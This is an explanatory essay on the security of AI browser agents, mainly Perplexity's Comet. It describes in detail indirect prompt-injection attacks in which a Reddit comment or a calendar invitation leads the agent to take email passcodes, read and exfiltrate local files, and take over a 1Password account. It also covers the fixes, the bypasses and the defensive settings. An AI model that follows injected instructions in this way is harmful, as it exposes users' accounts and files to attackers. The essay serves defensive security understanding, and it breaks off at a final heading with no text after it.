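# AI browser agents and the boundary between web pages, local files and passwords

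## How browsers protect files and passwords, and what an AI agent changes

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, in which an AI model can read pages and click, type and navigate for the user. Perplexity's Comet is one example, and Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome add the same ability to a browser people already use. When someone asks for a flight to London next Friday, the software finds the airline's site, fills in the form and pays. It works in the user's own browser, which is usually already signed in to email, a bank and a few shops. While the user is signed in (a logged-in session), each site accepts requests from that browser as the user's own. The same computer holds the user's files and often a password manager, which stores logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in when the user signs in.

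Web pages come from strangers, so browser makers have long had to let people open them without giving those strangers access to the user's files and accounts. Browser defences control what a page's code can do. An AI model reads a page's words and may act on them, which those defences never had to guard against.

### What a page's code can reach

Until the late 2000s, most browsers ran as a single program with all of the user's rights on the computer, so an attacker who exploited a serious bug in the page-drawing code gained those rights too. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Google split Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, into two parts. The browser kernel acts for the user and keeps the cookies and saved passwords, handles network traffic and draws the address bar. The rendering engine interprets pages and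 runs their scripts, and it acts only for "the web". It runs in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks nearly all of its direct requests. According to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*, a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory. Page code that needs a file or a network connection has to go through the browser kernel, which can block the request.

Barth and colleagues checked the design against a year of security holes that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 were in code that the design would have put in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have kept the attacker away from the disk. Before Chrome's first beta, they also learned that a borrowed component let pages read content from addresses that should have been off limits. The kernel blocked their test page's request for a file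 on the user's disk but fetched the content it requested from another website.

Users sometimes need to send files to websites, for example to attach one to an email. Chromium treats the user's choice of a file as permission to upload it. The kernel, rather than the page, opens the file picker, and once the user selects a file, the kernel records that this rendering engine may upload it, without asking again. Local addresses, which start with "file" where a web address has "https", follow a similar rule. An ordinary web page cannot request one, but a user can type one into the address bar and read the document. In both cases the browser decides based on who makes the request, and it already allows requests from software that types into the address bar for the user.

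The same-origin policy is the main rule separating one website from another. It stops content from one origin reading or changing content from another. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a web address. The "http" and "https" versions of example.com are therefore two origins, and a script on one cannot read the other's page. The policy is meant to let people visit sites they have no reason to trust without those sites interfering with their sessions elsewhere. Broadly, one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. Sending is allowed because banning it would also ban links, which the web depends on. The policy therefore protects against theft between sites by restricting reading, and once something has managed to read private data, sending it elsewhere is comparatively easy.

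In the 2008 design, only the rendering engine enforced this policy, so an attacker who took over the engine could read every site's cookies and all the saved passwords. Chromium's developers have since closed most of that gap with Site Isolation. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* explains that on desktop computers each site gets its own process, and the browser checks which site a process belongs to before giving it a cookie or password. On Android, where resources are tighter, only some sites get this protection, mainly those where the user has typed a password.

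### The person behind the click

Password managers add their own check, called domain matching. In the usual sequence, described in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), the user opens a page with a password field, the manager detects the form and offers a list of saved logins, and the user picks one. The list contains only logins that belong to the site. For example, a manager that holds a password for paypal.com will not fill it in at paypal.evil.com, according to *Princeton's CITP Research*, a notice from the password manager company 1Password. A convincing logo makes no difference because the software compares only addresses. A user on a lookalike page sees an empty list, which Bitwarden's *How password managers help prevent phishing* describes as a warning sign.

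The match is often looser than the same-origin policy. By default, 1Password matches logins by registered domain and known related domains, so a login saved for appleid.apple.com also comes up on developer.apple.com and icloud.com. A stricter setting requires the exact host. The company also concedes that browsers give it no perfect way to tell where a given part of a page came from. Partly for that reason, 1Password never fills a login without some action by the user, even when only one login matches. A malicious page can still trick people into clicking on the wrong thing, but the company says this exposes at most one matching item.

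Browsers require a human action for other features too. MDN's *Transient activation*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes a state that a window enters when the user clicks, taps or presses a key, but not when the mouse moves. Some features, such as opening a pop-up, work only in that state. Eric (2020) reports in *Browser basics user gestures* that the state lasts five seconds after a click in Chrome, and calls the protection weak, noting that it can both allow unwanted actions and block wanted ones. Firefox has applied the same test to its file picker since version 85, which included a fix by emilio (*File / Color input popup silently doesn't show up*). Chromium's developers also want to prevent page code that an attacker has hijacked from faking a gesture, but they list part of that work as unfinished.

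These protections all treat a click as evidence that the user intended the action. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, lists this assumption as one of three web protections that agents undo, along with origin isolation and the filtering of injected code. An agent can click when nobody is watching the page. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers told Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. The shop needed no hidden instructions to make this happen. A person might also have been fooled, but would have had to look at the shop before buying.

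### How an agent reads and acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly, in a loop, on behalf of a person. In a browser, the loop starts when ordinary software around the model, called the harness, captures the current page, either as a screenshot or as text with a number attached to each button, link and field. The model receives this with the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and it writes one next action, such as a click on element 1582 or on a point of the screen. The harness carries out the action and captures the changed page, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. The word "agent" covers both the model and the harness. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a planner,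 which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries them out; in simple agents, one model does both jobs.

When a user asks for a summary of the comments under a post, the model receives the request and the comments in a single input, called its context. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, they become part of one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model cannot reliably rank those tokens by who wrote them. A developer can mark where the page begins and tell the model to treat what follows only as material to summarize, but the mark and the instruction are also tokens in that sequence, so the model cannot reliably rank them above the comments.

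Databases once had a comparable flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text never becomes part of the command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that no such fix is in sight for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. NCSC concludes that these attacks may never go away entirely.

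A page also has more than one author. Iqbal cites figures showing that third parties appear on 92% of pages and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. Visitors add reviews and comments. The browser has a good deal of information about where these pieces came from, but most of it is lost in the text version that the model reads, where an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both become lines of text.

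Christodorescu and colleagues explain why an agent would be severely limited if it followed the simpler rule of ignoring every instruction it finds on a page. An agent asked to summarise a bug report, for example, may learn from the page that the bug depends on a second one, and a good summary then covers both. The agent has changed its plan because of something it read, as the user would have wanted. This differs from an attack in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, and the model can't observe either directly.

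### Comet and the one-time passcode

Indirect prompt injection is text in a page, email or document that an AI model treats as an instruction even though the user did not write it. The attacker never communicates with the agent and only has to leave the text where the agent will read it. Kim and colleagues rank this attacker as the most constrained of those they consider, and as highly realistic.

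Brave, a browser company that was building its own agent, found a concrete case of the problem while examining other companies' agents. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 20, 2025) reported that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In the demonstration, the page was a Reddit post with hostile text in a comment, and the user only clicked the summary button. Comet then went to the user's Perplexity account and to Gmail, where the user was already signed in. The attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time passcode, the short code that a site emails to confirm a sign-in, which together were enough to take over the Perplexity account.

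The attacker did not control Reddit or any of the other sites, and no script read another site's data, so in a narrow sense the same-origin policy held. The policy restricts code in pages but not the user, who may read an email in one tab and paste it into another. Comet read the mailbox as the user would have. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows a page's instructions. Later researchers tested seven AI browsers against the policy and measured how far such access extends.

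Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and shipped a first fix two days later. A retest on July 28 found the fix incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave later updated the post to say that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again. Brave competes with Perplexity, so its choice of target should be read with some care, but Perplexity did not dispute the original report. A retest can show that one piece of text no longer works as an attack, but the flaw is in how the model reads, so any text that wasn't tested might still work. This seems to be why the flaw wrongly appeared fixed on August 13.

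In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a second way to attack Comet, through screenshots of web pages. It also described a similar weakness in the Fellou browser, which sent a page's text to its model as soon as the user asked to visit the page. Chaikin and Sahib later added a finding about Opera Neon. They said the attacks all worked because the browsers mixed trusted user input with untrusted page content while having the power to act for the user.

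### Borrowed authority

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program in Comet's position, one that someone tricks into using authority they do not have themselves. Someone who posts a comment on Reddit cannot open a user's mailbox, for example, but can use the comment to mislead software that has access to it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the NCSC calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check, but if the confusion comes from the way the model processes text, there is no line of code to correct. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* describes detection and training, on the NCSC's argument, as doomed to failure. That is fair if the goal is to rule attacks out, but too strong if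 the goal is to make them rarer, since Iqbal grants that such measures reduce them.

The remaining defense is to limit the deputy's access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues apply this to a browser agent whose user wants it to report that a job is finished by commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to the rest of GitLab or to anything else in the user's session.

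Writing down the permissions an agent needs is easy for one request, but doing so for every request is an open research problem. The developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can declare its permissions once. An agent gets its task from a sentence the user types, and the next sentence may require different permissions. If the user then asks it to summarise the issue, the agent's context already contains whatever strangers wrote on that page, and software that works out the new permissions from that context may take in their text too. Wiping the context first is safe, but the agent then loses its record of what it was doing.

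Willison offers users a cruder test, which is whether one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Using that last ability to steal private data is called exfiltration. The theft fails if any of the three is missing, because the agent then has no secrets to leak, reads no hostile text or cannot send anything out. A typical agentic browser has all three as soon as the user signs in to a site. The ability to send information out is particularly hard to remove from a browser, because even a request to load a page or an image can carry data, and the web allows such requests by design.

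The damage from a theft depends on what the stolen data gives access to. In the Brave demonstration it was one account, but the attack went through a mailbox, which also receives passcodes and password resets for many others. Stolen local files can do more damage. In 2008, Barth and colleagues were worried about the password database and financial records on a user's disk, and a single document listing logins or recovery codes would be as harmful. Password managers are meant to limit the loss. If every site has a different password, a stolen login opens only one account, and 1Password similarly releases only one matching item for each click a user is tricked into making. Both protections apply when a web page tries to get logins out of the manager from outside. Software that operates the manager as its owner can reach more, especially since an unlocked 1Password extension can sign its user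 in to the 1Password website without asking for the account password again. The whole vault is then as accessible as any other site where the user is logged in. Of two later disclosures, one concerned Comet's access to local files and the other its access to an unlocked 1Password account.

### Hard and soft boundaries

Engineers can limit an agent with hard or soft boundaries. Ordinary code enforces a hard boundary, which holds whatever the model decides. Examples are the sandbox and a password manager's comparison of addresses. A soft boundary depends on a model's judgment. That model may be the agent's own, trained to refuse instructions from pages, or a second one that scans pages for attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues ask how useful a computer's memory protection would be if it worked only most of the time. A checkpoint that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which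 an attacker can search for, and nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always apply a rule.

Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Willison complains that vendors advertise detectors that catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of twenty would get past such a detector about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker may well do better, since they can learn from each failure what the detector looks for.

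A hard limit can still be in the wrong place. The same-origin policy is as hard as any rule in the browser, but it blocked nothing in the Comet case because it applied to scripts and the agent was not a script. Placing a new limit well is also difficult because many agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and at that level a click that opens a photograph looks the same as a click that sends a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest one solution, which is to write the rules for the messages the browser sends to websites, where the two actions can be told apart.

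The four remedies that Chaikin and Sahib proposed after the Comet attack fall on different sides of this line. The first was for the browser to keep the user's request separate from the page's text when it passes both to the model. That helps, but the boundary is soft because the model must still keep to the separation. The second was an independent check of each proposed action against the user's request, which is also soft if another model does the checking. The third was a confirmation prompt before a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Code can guarantee that the prompt appears, but stopping a harmful action then depends on a user who may have already approved many other prompts and who sees only what this one displays.

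The fourth was to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and to grant it as few permissions as possible. They asked whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Without that access, Comet could not have fetched the passcode, however its model interpreted the comment.

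## Comet and the user's local files

The attack on Comet that Brave published in August 2025 took data from the user's online accounts. On March 3, 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced attacks that reached files on the user's disk. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, researchers sent a calendar invitation from a test Google account for an attacker to one for a victim. The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting and did nothing more. Comet read the invitation, went to a website that the researchers controlled, and then opened the folders on the victim's computer. It found and read a file of dummy logins, then sent the contents to the researchers' server by putting them in the address of a page it loaded. In one run, Comet showed a warning, but only after it had sent the data. In another, it worked in the background and showed no warning.

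Zenity sells security software for AI agents, so alarming results are good for its business. But Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical.

### Three boundaries

The first boundary was between the invitation and the user's instructions. The user wanted only to accept a meeting, but Comet treated part of the invitation's text as instructions for doing so. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, uses the term "injection" for any path by which outside data enters the model's context, including fetched web pages and attached PDFs. The calendar was one such path, and Zenity Labs says that any content the agent normally processes could have carried the attack. Perplexity had some warning from tests it hired Trail of Bits to run before Comet's launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and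 prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four techniques got private information out of Gmail because the agent did not treat outside content as untrusted.

Comet then went from web pages to files on the user's disk, opening local addresses with the user's permissions. It could therefore reach private data without relying on a logged-in session. Someone signed in only to a calendar could still have had a tax return or a list of passwords stolen.

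The last step, moving data from the disk to the network, was the easiest. The browser treated it as an ordinary page load, so it needed no special permission and the browser didn't ask for confirmation.

The theft needed all three crossings, so reliably blocking any one of them would have stopped it. The first can't be fully blocked because the model's confusion has no known cure. Blocking the third means restricting which addresses the agent may open, which limits ordinary browsing, although Chrome now does this partly by checking addresses that the model writes. Blocking the second disrupts browsing least because most browsing tasks don't need local files, and Perplexity made its main repair there.

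### Why the attack needed no software bug

Before writing any attack, the researchers opened a local folder in Comet by hand and saw the same listing that any browser shows. They then asked Comet to open it, and the agent did so and moved through the folders. Neither step broke a rule. Browsers have long displayed local files on the assumption that only the user can ask for them, and an ordinary browser enforces this by waiting for someone to type. In Comet, however, the model decided whether a task called for a local file after reading content written by strangers.

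Zenity Labs calls what happened next "intent collision". The agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan and cannot reliably tell them apart. It then treats opening a file as part of accepting the meeting.

The researchers could test the text on their own accounts as often as they liked, revising it until it worked with many different everyday requests. A real attacker could do the same and then send the target a single invitation. A detector's catch rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the failed attempts need never reach the target. But repeated testing also creates noticeable activity, which Zenity Labs points out gives defenders a chance to detect the attacker.

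The dispute over whether this is a vulnerability is partly about who has to fix it. "This is not a bug," said Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, who called it an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems. Bargury's *PleaseFix* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, lists Comet's access to the file system among "design choices, not vulnerabilities". In August 2026 Zenity, which had tested several agentic browsers, reported that some vendors had patched quickly while others treated the behavior as intended. Bargury is right that the model's confusion is inherent, since no patch removes it. But the missing limit on file system access was a more ordinary omission, and Perplexity was able to add that limit in code.

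### The repair and its gaps

Perplexity's new rule stops the agent from opening a local file address or acting on a page already open at one. The user can still type in the address and read the file. The agent now has roughly the same access to the disk as a web page, instead of the user's access. The rule is a hard boundary, and Zenity Labs praised Perplexity for treating the agentic browser itself as untrusted instead of letting the model decide.

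Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking the user to confirm sensitive actions of this kind, which is a soft boundary. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains why such prompts give only partial protection. An agent is likely to ask before something plainly risky, such as switching on the camera, but may not ask when an injected step looks like part of the task. In one of the paper's tests, OpenAI's Operator, which usually asked before posting a comment, posted an embarrassing one without asking because the user had told it to handle the whole job alone. A warning that appears after the page has loaded, as in one of the runs with Comet, also protects nothing, so code has to hold the action back until the user answers.

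According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks for approval before downloading a file, even on sites where the user has chosen to always allow its actions. Software can enforce this rule by holding the download until the user approves it. The guide also prohibits Claude from completing instructions that come from emails or web content. Only a model's judgment can apply that rule, because it requires recognizing which text is an instruction.

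The repair of Comet took 114 days from the first report to the confirmed fix. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on October 22, 2025. On November 21 Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports, raised it to P1, the highest severity. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on December 4, and the two companies met on December 17 to discuss repairs. Perplexity issued the first fix on January 23, 2026. Four days later the researchers confirmed that it blocked the original route, but they found another form of local address that still let the agent move through the folders. Perplexity started on a second patch that day, and the researchers extended their deadline for publishing from 90 days to 120. Perplexity issued the patch on February 11, and the researchers confirmed on February 13 that it worked.

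Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its browser research, lists two ways to bypass the block. The first is from January. The second appears to date from after the February confirmation, since the original timeline does not include it. Zenity reported the bypasses to Perplexity but does not say whether Perplexity has fixed the second.

These gaps were in a hard boundary, so the block could fail without a model misjudging anything. A rule in code gives the same result every time, but only for the cases its programmers covered. If the rule looks for particular forms of address, any other form that the browser accepts for the same file will get past it. The two bypasses suggest that Comet's block worked this way. A check when the browser opens a file on the disk would catch every form, and Chromium's sandbox already works at that level for page code.

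Even a perfect block on local addresses would leave other routes to a user's files. Programs on a computer often serve pages that only that computer can open, and Zenity found that Comet could reach these too. Its researchers used one such program to take full control of the machine, including its files. Browser extensions are another route. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to hijack the AI features of five Chromium-based products. Some of their demonstrations could access files.

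Zenity concludes that as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, there is almost always another way to achieve the same result. This is a fair warning against blocking attack methods one by one as researchers report them, but it is less convincing against limits placed around the agent as a whole. Perplexity has since moved toward such limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*, reports that the company made its "AI sandbox" open source in October, and that Perplexity says the software can keep agents contained.

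### What different agents can reach

Comet's agent started with the browser's full view of the disk, but other designs give an agent much less access or much more. Shapira and colleagues sort agents by where they run. Remote agents, such as Operator, work in a browser on the provider's computers and cannot see the user's disk. Extensions run in the user's own browser, with its logged-in sessions, and can read local files only if the user allows it. A third group starts a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the user's cookies or saved passwords.

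An agent that runs in a fresh browser is still a program on the user's machine. Browser Use, an agent of this type, has access to local files by default. When Shapira and colleagues asked it to summarize a page on their test site, a comment on the page led it to open the computer's hosts file, a system file that matches site names to network addresses, and send the contents to their server. A hosts file is rarely secret, but the same access covers files that are. Separating an agent from the user's accounts therefore doesn't protect the user's documents, which need a separate restriction on file access.

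An agent built into a browser can have less access than Comet's originally did. The agent in OpenAI's browser, Atlas, could use sites where the user was signed in, but according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, it could not access the file system or other apps, download files, run code in the browser or install extensions. OpenAI soon moved away from that design. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and directed users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension, with downloads among the improvements.

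Extensions start with less access to the disk, and their makers provide more in different ways. If users want OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to upload a file through Chrome, OpenAI tells them to change a browser setting so that the Codex extension can access local addresses. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says that the extension can read the current tab without extra setup, but that tasks involving local files also need the Claude desktop app to be open and connected.

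Desktop programs have the widest access, since they are largely meant for working with files. OpenAI says its desktop app can use local files and other apps with the user's permission, and that Codex can work with folders and terminals, where developers type commands. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the app's browser keeps its own state, so the agent does not inherit the sessions in the user's Chrome. The user has to choose the extension to give the agent those sessions. This partly separates the user's accounts from a program that may already have access to their files, but the agent still reads untrusted pages while it has that access.

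A browser inside a file-handling program can also have conventional bugs. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Zorz (2026) reported on October 29 that flaws in the browsers inside Codex and the code editor VS Code let a single file read a developer's whole disk. Neither product had a patch at that point.

### Giving the agent one file

Some ordinary tasks require access to local files. People want an agent to attach a CV to a job application or a receipt to an expense claim, summarize a saved PDF, or test a web page they are still writing. Perplexity's rule stops the agent from summarizing the PDF or testing the page when it is open at a local address. The rule need not prevent uploads, which can go through the browser's file picker, but the agent can no longer browse folders to find the right receipt. Shapira and colleagues recommend blocking local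 addresses as one part of least privilege, and they acknowledge that overly tight permissions can break legitimate work on complex tasks.

The Codex setting is much broader than uploading one file requires, because it covers local addresses in general. It stays on after the upload unless the user switches it off. Access to a single folder is narrower, but how much that helps depends on what else is in the folder. Zenity Labs mentions forgotten backups in a Documents folder as something an attacker would hope to find, and Documents is a natural folder to share with an agent.

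According to Anthropic, a user of Claude in Chrome can give the agent one image and say where to upload it. The user chooses the file, and a hostile page cannot obtain others through the agent if the agent has no other access to the disk. Chromium's file picker works on the same principle. The destination is harder to secure. If it is specified only in the user's typed instruction, it is a soft boundary, and an injected instruction could still send the image somewhere else. That would expose one image, which the user had already decided to share with someone.

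A still narrower permission would separate reading a file from sending it. To attach a CV, the agent only has to click the upload button, and the browser can pass the file from the picker to the site without showing the contents to the model. Code could then restrict the file to that one site. To summarise a document, the agent needs to read it without sending it, which is harder to enforce because the agent could send the text out through any page it loads afterwards. The browser would have to clear the document from the model's context before letting the agent load another page. To fill in an expense claim from a receipt, the agent needs both permissions at once, and the best available limit may be a confirmation prompt that names the file and the site that will receive it.

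## Comet inside an unlocked 1Password account

On November 3, 2025, twelve days after reporting the file attack, Zenity Labs reported a second attack on Comet to Perplexity and 1Password. It also began with a calendar invitation that the user asked Comet to handle. This time the agent went to 1Password.com, where customers can open their vaults and manage their accounts. In one version the attacker obtained a stored login, and in another the whole account. Perplexity's fix for local files would not have stopped either version, because the vault is at an ordinary web address.

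### Two secrets against outsiders

1Password keeps an encrypted copy of customers' data on its servers and designed the encryption to protect that data even if someone steals the copy. 1Password's *Account password and Secret Key* describes two secrets that 1Password never receives and that together produce the encryption key. The user memorizes the account password, and the user's device generates the Secret Key at sign-up. It includes 26 random characters from a set of 31, which gives 31²⁶ possibilities, slightly more than 2¹²⁸.

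The account password is much weaker than the Secret Key because people have to remember it. 1Password estimates that the average one has about 40 bits of entropy, or roughly a trillion possibilities, which a computer can work through. But a thief who has only the server's data can't test guesses, because without the Secret Key a correct password fails in the same way as a wrong one. Signing in on a new device also requires both secrets, so someone who tricks a user into revealing only the account password still can't sign in there.

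A 1Password account has less protection on a computer the user has already signed in from. The apps and browser store the Secret Key there so the user doesn't have to type it, and only the account password, which the user types to unlock the vault, still protects it. Barker (2024) explains in *How 1Password protects information on your devices (and when it can’t)* that stored information is safest while 1Password is locked. The company excludes many attacks on the user's own device from its threat model, the set of dangers it designs against, partly because no mainstream tool can protect secrets on a fully compromised computer. 1Password also says that its extension assumes the user trusts the browser, and that it cannot detect malware controlling one.

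Those exclusions are easier to defend when an attacker has to get malicious software onto someone's computer, but with Comet the attacker only had to send an invitation. The 1Password app checks a browser's code signature on Mac and Windows, but a valid signature only identifies the browser's maker. Comet was a genuine browser that the user had chosen and 1Password supported.

### Eight hours and an automatic sign-in

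1Password announced its extension for Comet in September 2025, and some customers objected. Speaking for the company, 1P_Blake (2025) tried to reassure them in *1Password now available in Comet, the AI-powered browser by Perplexity* that the extension worked exactly as it did in Chrome or Safari, with no special integration that exposed more data. In those browsers, however, a person had normally done the clicking. One customer replied on September 20 that an AI browser can't tell data from commands, and that one with access to 1Password could leak its contents. Zenity Labs reported such a leak about six weeks later.

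The attack depended on two default settings. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the 1Password extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours, and while unlocked it automatically signed the user in to 1Password.com. A user who unlocked it once could therefore have left the whole vault within the agent's reach for that entire time.

Automatic sign-in has its own check, which 1Password explains in an advisory about a different weakness. The website requests sign-in details from the extension, which supplies them only to approved addresses. These originally included every page on 1Password's domains, even some marketing pages hosted on other companies' platforms. The company later limited the list to the pages needed for signing in. To exploit the broader list, an attacker would first have had to compromise one of the marketing pages, and 1Password says nobody did. The narrower list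 helps against a compromised page but not against Comet, which went to the real sign-in page, because the check identifies which page sent the request, not whether the user or the agent opened it.

### A leaked login and a lost account

In the first demonstration, Comet sent the username and password from one vault entry to the researchers' server. In the second, it changed the account password to one the researchers had chosen, then sent them the account's email address and Secret Key, so they had everything they needed to sign in as the owner on a new device. Both times, the user saw only that Comet had finished with the meeting.

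The Secret Key is practically impossible to guess, but the attacker didn't have to, because Comet was signed in as the owner. Owners need to be able to see the key so they can keep a backup.

Zenity Labs says the first attack could be extended to several logins. The second does more lasting damage, because after the user closes the browser, the attacker can come back and read everything in the vault, including notes and recovery codes for other services.

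Multi-factor authentication would have blocked the takeover because the attacker would have had the password and Secret Key but not the required second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The attack would still have changed the owner's password, which 1Password says it cannot reset. Single sign-on, in which employees sign in through their company's identity system, would have stopped the attack earlier. Zenity Labs says that users would then have needed an administrator's approval to reset the password.

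Neither would have stopped the first attack, because Comet was using a browser where the user had already signed in, and it could read an entry without changing the account. Multi-factor authentication is still worth having, but 1Password leaves individual users to set it up.

### Whose problem is it?

1Password decided on November 24, 2025, that the behavior was not a vulnerability in its product. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, published on January 30, Hall and Sen (2026) call it an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when agents act on untrusted content with a user's permissions. They say the attack did not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its security controls. They add that domain matching still worked, that the extension handles one item at a time and has no command for exporting the vault, and that neither people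 nor agents can use the extension while it is locked.

The lock would have kept the agent from using the extension to enter the vault. The other limits had little bearing on this attack. Domain matching did not apply because Comet read the login on 1Password's own website. The limit of one item at a time applies to the extension, but on the website an agent can open one entry after another. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an agent signed in there could view or edit items and change account settings.

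Zenity Labs agrees that the vulnerability is not specific to 1Password, and it also reported 1Password's view that the root cause lay in how Comet runs its agent. The two companies disagree about how much users should have to do to protect themselves. 1Password had added protective settings, but users had to find them and turn them on. Zenity Labs objected that this left users at risk by default.

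1Password is right about the cause, since a password manager can't fix the way Comet reads invitations. But automatic sign-in was 1Password's feature, and it gave anything operating the unlocked extension a way into the full vault. The company also had reason to expect agents to use automatic sign-in. A customer in the September discussion quoted a 1Password email suggesting that people ask Comet to use 1Password to sign in to their email or a news site.

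The best argument for keeping the defaults is that changing them would inconvenience the many customers who don't use agentic browsers and so don't face this attack. 1Password has since avoided this problem by changing the extension's behavior only while an agent is in control.

### What has changed since the disclosure

Cohen and Culea (2026) announced Agentic Mode in *1Password for Claude* on July 16. When a compatible agent takes control of the browser, the 1Password extension hides its interface, and the agent can use only the logins that the user approves for that task. 1Password introduced Agentic Mode alongside agentic autofill for Claude, but it also works for people who have not set up autofill. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says Agentic Mode is on by default.

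1Password also addressed the route that Comet had used. On August 11, 1P_SimonH (2026) announced in *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* that the extension now prevents automatic sign-in to 1Password.com during an Agentic Mode session. Users don't have to turn this on.

The protection works only with compatible agents. Cohen and Culea say Agentic Mode supports agents besides Claude, but neither they nor the August announcement name Comet. Outside Agentic Mode, the old defaults appear to remain. The extension's release notes from June 30 to December 1, 2026, record no other change to automatic sign-in to 1Password.com and no new default lock time. On Mac and Windows, "Balanced", the middle of 1Password's three locking presets, still has an eight-hour limit. Zenity's criticism of the defaults is therefore out of date for Claude users but may still be correct for Comet users.

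### What the settings can do

In December 2025, 1Password added a setting to switch off automatic sign-in, according to 1P_SimonH in *December 2025 at 1Password*. Using it is a minor inconvenience, since the user only has to sign in separately when visiting the vault's website, and the extension and apps can handle most everyday tasks. The setting is a hard boundary against automatic sign-in, but it does not protect someone who has signed in to the website manually and left it open, because the agent can use that session. The website has its own lock timer for this reason.

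The "Ask before filling" setting for logins covers a different case, in which the agent gets the extension to fill in a saved login. With the setting on, the user has to approve each fill in a pop-up. Zenity Labs says an agentic browser cannot see this pop-up, and 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* says websites cannot hide it, so it is more reliable than a confirmation that appears only if the agent decides to ask. On some sites that block pop-ups, the prompt doesn't appear and 1Password fills nothing until the user goes to the extension, which is annoying but safe. According to Zenity Labs, the attack would have been impossible with both of these settings on.

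The prompt also gives the user back the decision to fill a login, which the agent had taken over. 1Password generally considers a login the user's responsibility once they decide to fill it. If an agent starts the fill without a prompt, the user hasn't made that decision.

Shorter lock times help less than they seem to. According to 1Password, the timer measures how long the computer has gone without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity, so even a five-minute limit may never run out while someone is working. The victim in this attack had just asked Comet to handle a meeting. A short limit is more useful when the user starts a long task and walks away, provided the agent's own clicks do not count as activity. The "Strict" preset locks 1Password whenever it is not in use, but the user then has to unlock it every time. Hall and Sen also suggest locking the extension before browsing untrusted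 content, though few people would think of their own calendar as untrusted.

Comet's list of blocked sites is the strongest of these remedies. The agent cannot operate on any site the user adds to it. If 1Password.com had been on the list, both attacks would have failed, whatever the invitation contained. Zenity Labs includes the list among the measures Perplexity introduced by February 13, 2026, though *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser* had described a similar control in November 2025. Companies can impose restrictions on their employees, which Perplexity says it cannot override.

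Users have to add each site to the list themselves, so someone might remember the password manager and forget the mailbox that receives password resets. Perplexity could block the websites of well-known password managers by default, without 1Password's help. This would rarely inconvenience users, since few tasks require an agent to browse a vault. Google, which makes both Gemini in Chrome and Google Password Manager, can coordinate the two products itself.

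Perplexity also used the attack to improve its injection detector. The detector is still a soft boundary, but it protects Comet users who keep the default settings. For them, better detection and stricter confirmation prompts were the main improvements after the disclosure.

### Do people read the prompts?

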